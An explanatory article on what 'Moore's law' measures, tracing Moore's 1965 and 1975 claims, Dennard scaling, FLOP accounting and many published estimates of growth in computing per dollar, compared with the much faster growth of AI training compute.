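# Moore's law at 25 percent a year and the growth of AI training compute

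## Moore's law, computing speed and growth rates

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years in the version that the engineer Gordon Moore gave in 1975. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip (or integrated circuit) is a piece of silicon that carries many of them, wired together. People also use the name loosely for any steady improvement in computer hardware. Forecasts of artificial intelligence use it in this loose sense, often for a rate of roughly 25 percent a year. The amount of computation used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. The two rates can both be correct despite the large gap between them, because they describe different things.

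### What Moore claimed

In 1965 Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. He reasoned that adding components to a simple circuit lowers the cost of each, because more components share one piece of silicon and one package. Past a certain point, however, defects ruin a growing share of the chips, and the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965, and he expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for that rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000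 components by 1975.

Moore based his bold extrapolation on only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

The prediction nevertheless held up well enough that Moore, by then at Intel, returned to it a decade later to ask where the growth had come from. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised the density of components about 32-fold. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on insulation and wiring. He expected chip area and line width to keep improving at the old pace, but thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four.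 He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s. His numbers support this, since without cleverness the increase over 16 years is 640-fold, which is a factor of 1.5 a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

Both statements are about how many components fit on a chip, and the first is also about cost. Neither gives a rate for computing speed. Intel's *Press Kit* likewise says today that the number of transistors doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost". A third version, a doubling every 18 months, does concern speed, but it is not Moore's. Chang, in *The Great Divergence*, a blog post for the chip company MediaTek, attributes it to the Intel executive David House, who combined the growing number of transistors with faster clocks and better processor designs. Over time, people began to confuse the versions. The National Research Council's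 *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), by an American expert committee, observed that the public had come to take Moore's law as a promise that computers in general would get faster.

### From more transistors to more speed

That reading was reasonable for about three decades because of a property of transistors called Dennard scaling. Moore had remarked in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit of area. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) turned this remark into rules for the type of transistor that modern chips use.

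Suppose an engineer divides every dimension of the transistor by a factor κ, divides the voltages by κ as well, and multiplies by κ the concentration of the impurity atoms that give the silicon its electrical properties. The electric field inside the device then stays the same, so the small transistor behaves like a miniature of the large one. Three things follow for a circuit:

- It takes up 1/κ² of the area, so κ² times as many circuits fit on the chip.
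- Its delay falls to 1/κ, so it can switch κ times as often.
- Its power consumption falls to 1/κ².

The power per unit of area is therefore multiplied by κ² × 1/κ² = 1, so it is unchanged. A chip with many more transistors, each faster, gets no hotter than its predecessor. Dennard and colleagues checked the rules on two sets of real devices that differed by a factor of five. After they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two sets of measurements were quite similar. However, they reported that the small current that leaks through a transistor near its "off" state did not scale with the rest.

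The National Research Council explains that, in practice, κ was about 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next. Each generation therefore had twice as many transistors (1.4² ≈ 2) and a clock about 1.4 times faster, which gave nearly three times the potential computation at the same power and cost. Designers raised clock rates even faster than the shrinking alone allowed, which increased power consumption. In the 1980s and 1990s, the performance of a single processor rose about 10,000-fold.

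The exception in the 1974 paper ended this. A lower operating voltage requires a lower threshold, the voltage at which a transistor turns on, and leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts by which the threshold falls. Thresholds were historically near 800 millivolts, high enough that leakage didn't matter. By the early 2000s leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's total power, and engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. Without that reduction, a new generation run at full speed would consume about twice the power per unit of area. To stay within the old power limit, a designer could run only half of the new chip at the higher speed, for a gain of 1.4 times instead of nearly three.

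According to the National Research Council, growth in single-processor performance slowed sharply around 2004. Before then, performance grew about 100-fold per decade, or 58 percent a year, using clock rate as a stand-in. For the years after, the committee measured and projected growth of only about 2-fold per decade, or 7 percent a year. Transistor counts kept rising exponentially, so Moore's law still held in its original sense, but not in the popular sense of rapidly increasing processor speed.

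Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on a chip. This helps only when a task divides into parts that can run at the same time. Much ordinary software does not divide this way, but the arithmetic of AI does, and AI chips specialise in it. More transistors can therefore still let these chips do considerably more computation per second, even when clock speed barely rises.

### Counting computation

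Clock rate is a poor measure of such chips, so researchers count arithmetic operations instead. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the amount of work and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures speed, so work equals speed multiplied by time. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the work and "FLOPS" for the speed, and the two are easy to confuse.

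A chip's peak performance is the highest FLOP/s on its specification sheet. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), an online guide, uses the example of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022 that is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s, or just under 10¹⁵. This rating applies to numbers stored in 16 bits. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Two peak figures are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same number format, or if the buyer can use the shorter one.

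Real workloads achieve only part of the hardware's peak performance, and that share is called utilisation. Epoch AI measured utilisation between 30 and 75 percent for most of the neural networks it tested. Developers do not always publish the figure, so researchers often have to guess it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest assuming 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other models, but they say they are unsure which rate is best.

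Training compute is the total FLOP needed to train a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* limits this to the final version of the system, which excludes failed runs, preliminary experiments and the computation used to run the model after release. Frontier models are those among the largest by training compute when released.

Take a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that runs for one day (86,400 seconds) at 40 percent utilisation:

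10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 86,400 s ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The same multiplication, with more chips, gives the training compute of a real model. OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI estimated the total at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming 16-bit numbers, a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip and 30 percent utilisation. The chip in the first example would need about 234 days to do this much computation, or 234 such chips could do it in one day. Training compute depends on the number of chips, the length of the run, the peak performance of each chip and the utilisation. Only peak performance is a property of the chip, so a developer with enough money can multiply training compute without any improvement in hardware.

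Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, usually stated as FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price. It can rise even as chips become more expensive. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), about six times as much, but Epoch AI calculates that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

### Growth rates and doubling times

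Growth at a steady annual rate compounds, because each year's increase applies to everything accumulated so far. At 25 percent a year a quantity of 1 becomes 1.25 after one year, 1.56 after two and 9.3 after ten. (Adding up ten separate increases of 25 percent would give only 3.5.) For an annual growth rate r, written as a decimal:

Doubling time in years = log 2 ÷ log (1 + r)

Replacing log 2 with log 10 gives the time for a tenfold increase, which is always about 3.3 times the doubling time. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM, and forecasters often state fast growth in OOMs per year.

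| Annual growth | Factor per year | Doubling time | Tenfold time | OOMs per year | Where the rate occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 3.1 years | 10.3 years | 0.10 | Hardware rate in many AI forecasts |
| 41% | 1.41 | 2 years | 6.6 years | 0.15 | Transistors per chip, 1975 version |
| 49% | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 0.17 | AI-chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) |
| 59% | 1.59 | 1.5 years | 5 years | 0.20 | The 18-month version |
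| 100% | 2 | 1 year | 3.3 years | 0.30 | Components per chip, 1965 version |
| 400% | 5 | 5.2 months | 17 months | 0.70 | Frontier training compute since 2020 (Epoch AI) |

The 1975 version of Moore's law amounts to growth of 41 percent a year, well above the 25 percent often called Moore's law. Over ten years, growth of 25 percent a year gives a 9-fold increase, 41 percent a 32-fold increase and 49 percent a 54-fold increase. Percentages are easy to misread when growth is very fast. Growing "fivefold a year" means an increase of 400 percent, not 500 percent, which would be sixfold.

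A more common confusion comes from quoting the same progress sometimes as a gain in performance and sometimes as a fall in price. *The Economist* used both in 2010 when it wrote that the capacity of chips would "double or their prices halve roughly every 18 months", a sentence that the National Research Council (2011) reproduced in a set of slides. Doubling the computing a dollar buys is equivalent to halving its price, but a 25 percent gain is not equivalent to a 25 percent fall in price. If a dollar buys 25 percent more computing than it did a year ago, a fixed amount of computing costs 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80 of its former price, a fall of 20 percent. A 25 percent fall in price is faster progress, because a dollar then buys 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as much. A forecaster who reads a 25 percent annual price decline as a 25 percent performance gain will expect about 9 times as much computing per dollar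 after ten years, when the price decline implies almost 18 times as much.

Even a mistake of that size is small compared with the difference between the first and last rows of the table. Computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.25 a year, while the compute used to train a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 5 a year. At 25 percent a year, hardware takes a little over seven years to improve as much as training compute has grown in one.

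## What a figure of 25 percent a year measures

Several separate measurements give growth rates close to 25 percent a year, mostly for the amount of computing a dollar buys. They cover different chips and different years, so their agreement is partly a coincidence. No single study or author appears to be the origin of the figure. Gordon Moore never gave it, and even the slower of his two predictions amounts to 41 percent a year.

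Round numbers may also help explain why the figure is common. Growing tenfold in ten years works out to about 26 percent a year (10^(1/10) ≈ 1.259), and so does doubling every three years (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.260). Anyone who starts from either rule of thumb and rounds the annual rate gets about 25 percent, whatever quantity is growing.

### Five quantities under one name

People use "Moore's law" for at least five quantities:

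- transistors per chip, the quantity that Moore wrote about
- speed per chip, either the peak FLOP/s or a score on standard test programs
- speed per dollar, or price-performance
- speed per watt, which limits how much computing a given supply of electricity can support
- the quality-adjusted price of processors, meaning the price after economists have removed the effect of improvements in the product

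*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes improvements in price-performance as predicted by Moore's law. Grace (2017), a researcher at the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, makes the shift to price-performance explicit with the phrase "price performance Moore's Law".

Speed per chip, speed per dollar and speed per watt grow at different rates even for the same chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia released for data centres up to 2025. A GPU does many calculations in parallel and is now the usual chip for AI. For 32-bit numbers, peak speed per chip rose 51 percent a year. Release prices rose 15 percent a year, so speed per dollar rose only 31 percent. Rated power rose about 5 percent a year, so speed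 per watt rose roughly 45 percent. For 16-bit numbers the three rates are higher, at 62 percent per chip, 41 percent per dollar and about 55 percent per watt. The six rates range from 31 to 62 percent a year, all above 25 percent.

Lower values come from other chips and earlier periods. One of them, for the cost of a transistor, comes from *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020). Each new generation of manufacturing technology halved a transistor's area, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed roughly constant over the long run, so the cost of a transistor halved too. Until the mid-1990s a new generation arrived about every three years, which implies that the cost fell 21 percent a year. Generations then arrived every two years until 2014, which implies a fall of almost 30 percent a year.

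A rate of 25 percent is in the middle of that range, but there it means a fall in cost, equivalent to 33 percent more transistors per dollar. The rates are also idealised, because they assume that the area per transistor shrinks by 50 percent per generation. According to Flamm, figures Intel gave its shareholders imply that it shrank by about 38 percent per generation between roughly 2002 and 2012.

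Growth in the speed of CPUs, the main chips in ordinary computers, also came near 25 percent a year as it slowed. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) tracked it in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* using scores from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that publishes results on standard test programs. Performance rose 60 percent a year from 1990 to 2000, 41 percent from 2000 to 2004 and 29 percent from 2004 to 2013. The last rate is far above the National Research Council's 7 percent for the years after 2004. The Council measured the speed of a single processor, whereas the SPEC score behind the 29 percent counts the work that all the processors on a chip do in parallel.

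Sun and colleagues (2019), whose work Epoch AI cites, estimated a similar rate for speed per watt. They studied more than 4,000 GPUs and found that it doubled every three to four years, which is growth of 19 to 26 percent a year.

### Measurements of computing per dollar

Most figures near 25 percent a year measure price-performance. AI Impacts began to measure it because many forecasts of AI assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its usual rate, and nobody at the project knew whether it still was. Its *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looks for the cheapest computing on sale at each date. It concentrates on GPUs because they were substantially cheaper per unit of speed than CPUs, supercomputers or rented computing.

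The main dataset came from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and of Intel's Xeon Phi processors. It combined peak speed for 32-bit numbers with what appeared to be the manufacturers' recommended prices at launch. AI Impacts read the trend off a graph. The best price-performance had improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten years. That is tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26 percent a year, so 25 percent is close to the top of the range.

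A second dataset gave a value inside that range. Passmark, a company that runs its own speed tests, publishes a list of the GPUs that offer the most performance for their price, and AI Impacts retrieved old copies from an internet archive. The top entries fluctuated in a way that suggested errors, so AI Impacts followed the 95th percentile of the list instead. Price-performance there doubled every 3.7 years, which is growth of about 21 percent a year.

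Both results looked slow compared with the usual historical rate, which was tenfold in about four years, or 78 percent a year. Grace concluded that the time for a tenfold improvement had grown to about twelve years. The older rate is uncertain, however. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes one long series that shows it, a Wikipedia list of what a billion FLOP/s cost in different years. Many entries had no good support, and the one for 2015 was less than a tenth of any price that AI Impacts could find. Grace also noted that records of past trends disagreed. Some of the apparent slowdown may therefore come from a baseline that was too steep. AI Impacts had found errors in its own figures mainly by investigating results that looked unbelievable, so it warned that the remaining errors probably favoured results that it found believable.

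The project returned to the question with much better price data. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), whose main author was Asya Bergal, uses 38,138 online prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020, adjusted for inflation. The answer depended on both the price and the number format:

- For 32-bit numbers at these retail prices, the cheapest computing improved tenfold in about 17 years, or 15 percent a year.
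- For 32-bit numbers at launch prices, in a separate dataset that starts in 2007, it improved tenfold in about 12.5 years, or 20 percent a year.
- For 16-bit numbers at retail prices, from 2015 to 2020, it improved tenfold in about 10 years, or 26 percent a year.
- For 16-bit "fused multiply-adds", a combined multiplication and addition that newer Nvidia chips do in special circuits, it improved tenfold in about 5 years, or 58 percent a year.

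AI Impacts preferred retail prices because a GPU often gets cheaper after its launch. It suspected that the faster progress in 16-bit computing was partly catch-up, as designers devoted more of the chip to that format. If so, extrapolating the 16-bit rate would be risky, because designers can reassign the space on a chip only once.

The same analysis gives two figures near 25 percent a year that are easy to confuse. At launch prices, the cost of 16-bit computing fell by around 26 percent a year, so computing per dollar grew by roughly a third a year. At retail prices, the cost fell by only 21 percent a year, so computing per dollar grew by 26 percent a year.

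Epoch AI later cited Bergal's work and gave a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit computing, or 17 percent a year. That is about midway between the retail and launch estimates, but AI Impacts reported only those two estimates and favoured the slower one.

Epoch AI's own 2022 study covered more chips. It combined two existing datasets, giving 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted an exponential trend to their 32-bit speed per dollar. Epoch AI found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across the whole set, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. This is growth of 33 percent a year, with an interval of 29 to 36 percent.

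Epoch AI found the familiar 26 percent a year only in a subset of its data, the GPUs with the highest speed per dollar in each month, 57 in all. Their speed per dollar doubled every 2.95 years. Epoch AI called these "top" GPUs, but they were the best value for money, not necessarily the most powerful. AI Impacts had also followed the best buys, which is probably one reason its estimates are lower than Epoch AI's main result. If the best buys improve more slowly than the average GPU, the average is catching up with them.

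Speed per dollar rose faster in a third group, the 26 GPUs with price data that researchers had used to train notable AI systems. It doubled every 2.07 years, a growth rate of 40 percent a year. With so few chips, the interval was wide, from 25 to 57 percent a year. Epoch AI also suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, which would raise the trend without any faster progress in hardware. It concluded that the most reliable doubling time was about 2.5 years, or about 32 percent a year. A forecaster who cites this study for 26 percent is therefore using its estimate for the best buys, not its preferred rate.

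When the study appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Trends in GPU price performance*, a reader objected that individual GPUs differed by more than a factor of ten, so a doubling time with three significant figures was falsely precise. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the slope of a trend through hundreds of scattered points can still be fairly certain, and the confidence interval shows how certain. The reader also thought the trend after 2008 looked slower than a doubling every four years. That objection is more serious, because a single trend line can't show a change of pace.

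Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, looked for such a change by fitting a trend whose growth rate could change in 2015. Using Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs, with prices in 2021 dollars, they found that computing per dollar grew 39 percent a year until 2015 and 21 percent a year afterwards. This slowdown came later than the LessWrong reader thought. For CPUs, the average across four SPEC tests grew 23 percent a year between 2005 and 2015, and barely 3 percent a year after that.

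The published table for GPUs lists cost declines of 14.2 and 8.1 "% per year", but these figures are in hundredths of an order of magnitude. A decline of 8.1 therefore multiplies computing per dollar by 10^0.081, or about 1.21, each year. Someone who read 8.1 as an ordinary percentage would put recent progress at well under half its measured rate.

The following table brings the estimates together. It states each one as annual growth, with falls in price or cost converted into gains.

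| Quantity | Chips and number format | Period | Price basis | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Leading chips | 1975 projection | None | 41% | Moore |
| Transistors per dollar | Idealised, three-year generations | To mid-1990s | Manufacturing cost | 26% | Flamm |
| Transistors per dollar | Idealised, two-year generations | Mid-1990s to 2014 | Manufacturing cost | 41% | Flamm |
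| Speed per chip | Desktop CPUs, SPEC tests | 1990–2000 | None | 60% | Byrne and colleagues |
| Speed per chip | Desktop CPUs, SPEC tests | 2004–2013 | None | 29% | Byrne and colleagues |
| Speed per chip | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | None | 51% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Speed per dollar | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | About 2007–2017 | Launch | 15–26% | AI Impacts |
| Speed per dollar | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | 2011–2020 | Retail, 2019 dollars | 15% | AI Impacts |
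| Speed per dollar | Cheapest GPUs, 16-bit | 2015–2020 | Retail, 2019 dollars | 26% | AI Impacts |
| Speed per dollar | 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | Inflation basis not stated | 33% | Epoch AI |
| Speed per dollar | Best-value GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | Inflation basis not stated | 26% | Epoch AI |
| Speed per dollar | The same 470 GPUs, 32-bit | After 2015 | 2021 dollars | 21% | Coyle and Hampton |
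| Speed per dollar | CPUs, SPEC tests | 2005–2015 | 2021 dollars | 23% | Coyle and Hampton |
| Speed per dollar | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | Launch, not adjusted for inflation | 31% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Speed per watt | More than 4,000 GPUs | To 2019 | None | 19–26% | Sun and colleagues |
| Quality-adjusted price | Intel desktop CPUs | 2009–2013 | List prices | 72% | Byrne and colleagues |

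### Why one estimate for processors is so much higher

The last row is based on a price fall of 42 percent a year. At that rate, the same processor performance costs 0.58 times what it did a year earlier, so a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72 times as much. Over the same four years, the Producer Price Index, the official US measure of what producers charge, showed processor prices falling by only 6 percent a year. Most of this difference comes from how statisticians adjust for product improvements.

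The official index uses the matched-model method, which compares each chip's price with its price in the previous period and averages the changes. Suppose a chip costs $300 this year and next, and next year the manufacturer adds a chip that is 30 percent faster for the same price. The old chip's price has not changed and the new chip has no earlier price, so the index records no change. But a buyer of the new chip pays 23 percent less per unit of performance.

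The method works when manufacturers cut the price of old chips to keep them competitive with new ones, as Intel once did. Byrne and colleagues found that Intel cut the price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year. The share dropped to about 60 percent for chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and to about 20 percent for later ones. They could not tell whether Intel had stopped cutting prices or had only stopped showing the cuts in its public price list, because the company does not disclose what customers pay for each chip.

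Byrne and colleagues therefore used a hedonic index, which compares different products by their characteristics. In its simplest form, a regression relates each chip's price to its performance and date. The effect of the date shows how price changes over time for chips of equal performance, even when no single model stays on sale. They measured performance with SPEC scores and relied on prices from early in each chip's life, which they thought less likely to mislead.

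When they replaced the scores with technical characteristics such as clock speed, the index slowed sharply after 2004, much like the official one. They explain that clock speed stopped rising around then while Intel improved its processors in other ways, so a regression on clock speed misses most of the later progress.

Flamm disagrees with Byrne and colleagues. He built his own hedonic index from detailed characteristics of Intel's chips, checked it against retail as well as list prices, and found that price declines had slowed markedly. He thinks the rapid fall they report is most likely an artefact of variables missing from their regression. A chip's characteristics affect what it costs to make as well as how fast it runs, so even a perfect performance score would leave out some of their influence on price, which the regression could wrongly attribute to the passage of time. He adds that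 prices of memory chips and of custom chips from contract manufacturers also point to a slowdown.

The official figure is very probably too low for new processors. Intel's list prices for newly introduced chips fell 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, and Byrne and colleagues point out that the fall must be steeper once it is adjusted for quality. The 42 percent is less secure, because it covers only four years, depends on list prices whose meaning is uncertain, and changes greatly with the variables in the regression. Coyle and Hampton divided price by performance directly instead of using a regression on quality, and their 23 percent a year for CPUs lies between the official figure and the 42 percent. They used a different sample, weighted towards servers, so their result does not settle which is right, but it does make 72 percent a doubtful rate for computing in general.

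The 42 percent annual fall in price, even if correct, is adjusted for quality, so it already includes the gain in performance. Pilz and colleagues write that the price of Intel's processors fell by 42 percent a year from 2004 to 2013 while performance rose by 29 percent a year, and that both trends increased performance per dollar. Counting the gain twice would imply that performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.29 ÷ 0.58 = 2.22 a year, or 122 percent. The 42 percent also applies only to the years from 2009.

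### What to state along with the rate

A hardware growth rate is clear only if the quantity, the period, the price basis and the number format are stated. The price basis includes whether prices are launch or retail and whether they are adjusted for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation. If general prices rose 2.5 percent a year, their growth rate of 31 percent for 32-bit computing would become about 35 percent in constant dollars (1.313 × 1.025 ≈ 1.35).

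The number format can matter far more. According to "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or 90 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that measurements supporting it mix formats, comparing 16-bit speed on older chips with 4-bit speed on newer ones. They calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. A buyer who can use the shorter numbers gets the extra speed, but designers can't keep halving the number of bits.

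Specifying the chips also helps, since the best buys, the average GPU and the chips that AI laboratories use have all given different rates. A complete statement might be that, from 2015 to 2020, the amount of 16-bit computing a dollar bought from the cheapest GPUs grew about 26 percent a year, at retail prices adjusted for inflation. This wording would distinguish the rate from Moore's prediction about transistors and from the growth in performance per dollar of current AI chips, which Epoch AI puts at 49 percent a year.

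## How computing per dollar is measured for AI chips

The rate of 49 percent a year comes from a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which divided the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. Each chip therefore counts in proportion to the spending on it. *Trends in GPU price performance*, Epoch AI's 2022 study, counted each GPU model once, regardless of how many people bought it.

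### The calculation

Epoch AI covered 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, over the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The calculation needs three numbers for each chip:

- the units sold in each quarter, which Epoch AI mostly has to estimate from company accounts, analysts and press reports
- the chip's Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number
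- a representative purchase price for the chip itself, without the server that houses it

Multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number puts different number formats on one scale. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both equal about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. A chip that handles numbers half as long at twice the speed therefore has the same result on this scale. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000, the H100 provides about 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar.

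For all chips together, the formula is:

Performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Both sums include every chip sold in the quarter. The result equals the average of the chips' individual performance per dollar, weighted by spending. Epoch AI converts the spending into late-2025 dollars using the consumer price index.

Performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to about 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarterly values grows 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Without adjustment for inflation, the rate is 45 percent.

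The growth was very uneven. Epoch AI puts it at only 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and at roughly a doubling per year after that, as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) to the next one, Blackwell. The main Blackwell products are the GB200 and its successor, the GB300. The averages in this table follow from Epoch AI's quarterly data:

| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Share spent on GB200 and GB300 | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
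|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

By the end of 2025 most of the spending had already moved to Blackwell, and the average had almost stopped rising.

### One change of generation

Three years of data is a short record for hardware that improves in jumps. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar grew about 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40 percent a year. The fitted trend is steeper than this because the values were nearly flat at both ends and rose sharply in between. If the average stayed flat until the next generation arrived in volume, each additional quarter would lower the fitted growth rate.

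The change from Hopper to Blackwell was also a good one for buyers, but the previous change, from the A100 to the H100, was not. In early 2023, a dollar spent on the H100 bought only 27 percent more performance than a dollar spent on the A100, which had been shipping since mid-2020. In *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) likewise judged the H100 a poor improvement on the A100 per dollar of total cost, because its price was so much higher.

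The GB300 offered 2.9 times as much computing per dollar in mid-2025 as the H100 did in early 2023. From the A100 to the GB300, computing per dollar rose about 3.7-fold in five years, or 30 percent a year. This calculation uses Epoch AI's early 2023 price for the A100. If the chip cost more when it was new, progress since 2020 has been somewhat faster.

Part of the GB300's advantage depends on the number format. In Epoch AI's hardware data, it has the same 16-bit speed as the GB200, about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It costs more, but its performance per dollar in the 2026 analysis is about a third higher. The extra performance must come from shorter numbers, most likely 4-bit ones. If the GB300 is assigned the GB200's TPP, the fitted trend drops from 49 to about 40 percent a year. The lower rate is more relevant to developers who train with 16-bit numbers.

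The average can also change when companies buy a different mix of chips, even if the chips themselves stay the same. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened relative of the H100, to comply with US export rules for China, and it delivers only about 0.3 on the table's scale. It went on sale in early 2024, and the US government restricted its export in April 2025. Without the H20, average performance per dollar would have risen 15 percent instead of 6 percent between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, so some of the flat period was an effect of export policy. Over the full three years, leaving out the H20 raises the trend by only about two percentage points.

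The published confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data at random and refitting the trend each time. The interval therefore reflects scatter in the quarterly values, but not the error from a price that is wrong in every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data gives price ranges of $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023, $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300.

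Some evidence suggests that the Blackwell prices are too high. Epoch AI divided Nvidia's revenue by its estimated prices and got 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, but Nvidia's chief executive reported 3 million. Epoch AI also considers other explanations for the gap, including an error in how it divided the revenue between Hopper and Blackwell. If Blackwell prices were lower than estimated, the true trend would be steeper than 49 percent.

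### The seller's profit

A purchase price includes the seller's profit, which differs greatly between these chips. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei mostly sell to other companies, so Epoch AI uses their sale prices. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their suppliers.

Google's TPU v6e costs an estimated $1,600 to $1,900 to make. Google pays about $4,100 for it, because its partner Broadcom adds a margin. Amazon pays about $4,000 for its Trainium2. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to make, but Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

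At these prices, the TPU v6e provides 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as the GB200. Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's profit. At estimated production cost, the v6e provides only about 1.5 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as the B200. Production cost is the better basis for judging the technology, but a developer that has to buy from Nvidia pays the sale price.

This inconsistency affects the level of performance per dollar much more than its growth rate. A trend fitted only to the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately (A100, H100 and H200, H20, GB200 and GB300) shows growth of 48 percent a year, almost the same as for all 24 chips.

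Changes in profit margins affect the measured growth in computing per dollar. In Epoch AI's data, the price of the H100 falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on this chip bought 25 percent more performance in 2025 than in 2023, even though the chip had not changed.

Stronger competition could produce a larger gain of this kind. In the discussion under Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an online post about the future growth of training compute, one participant estimated that sellers' margins make up at most 60 percent of the cost of a complete training system. Removing them would multiply computing per dollar by up to 2.5, equal to nearly three years of growth at 40 percent a year. This gain could happen only once, so it would not justify a higher long-run growth rate.

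### The cost of a whole system

Epoch AI's 2026 analysis excludes the cost of servers, networks, buildings and electricity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100s costs about 38 percent more than the chips alone. Including such costs lowers performance per dollar, but it changes the growth rate only if they rise faster or more slowly than chip prices.

Nesov included these other capital costs. He estimated that a training system with 100,000 H100s costs $4 billion to $5 billion, or about $45,000 per chip, and that each chip supplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. For the GB200, he started from a price of about $4 million for a rack of 72 chips, or about $55,000 per chip, with each chip supplying 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The cost of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore fell from $45,000 to about $22,000. Nesov counted two years between the two systems, so by his estimate computing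 per dollar grew by a factor of 1.42 a year.

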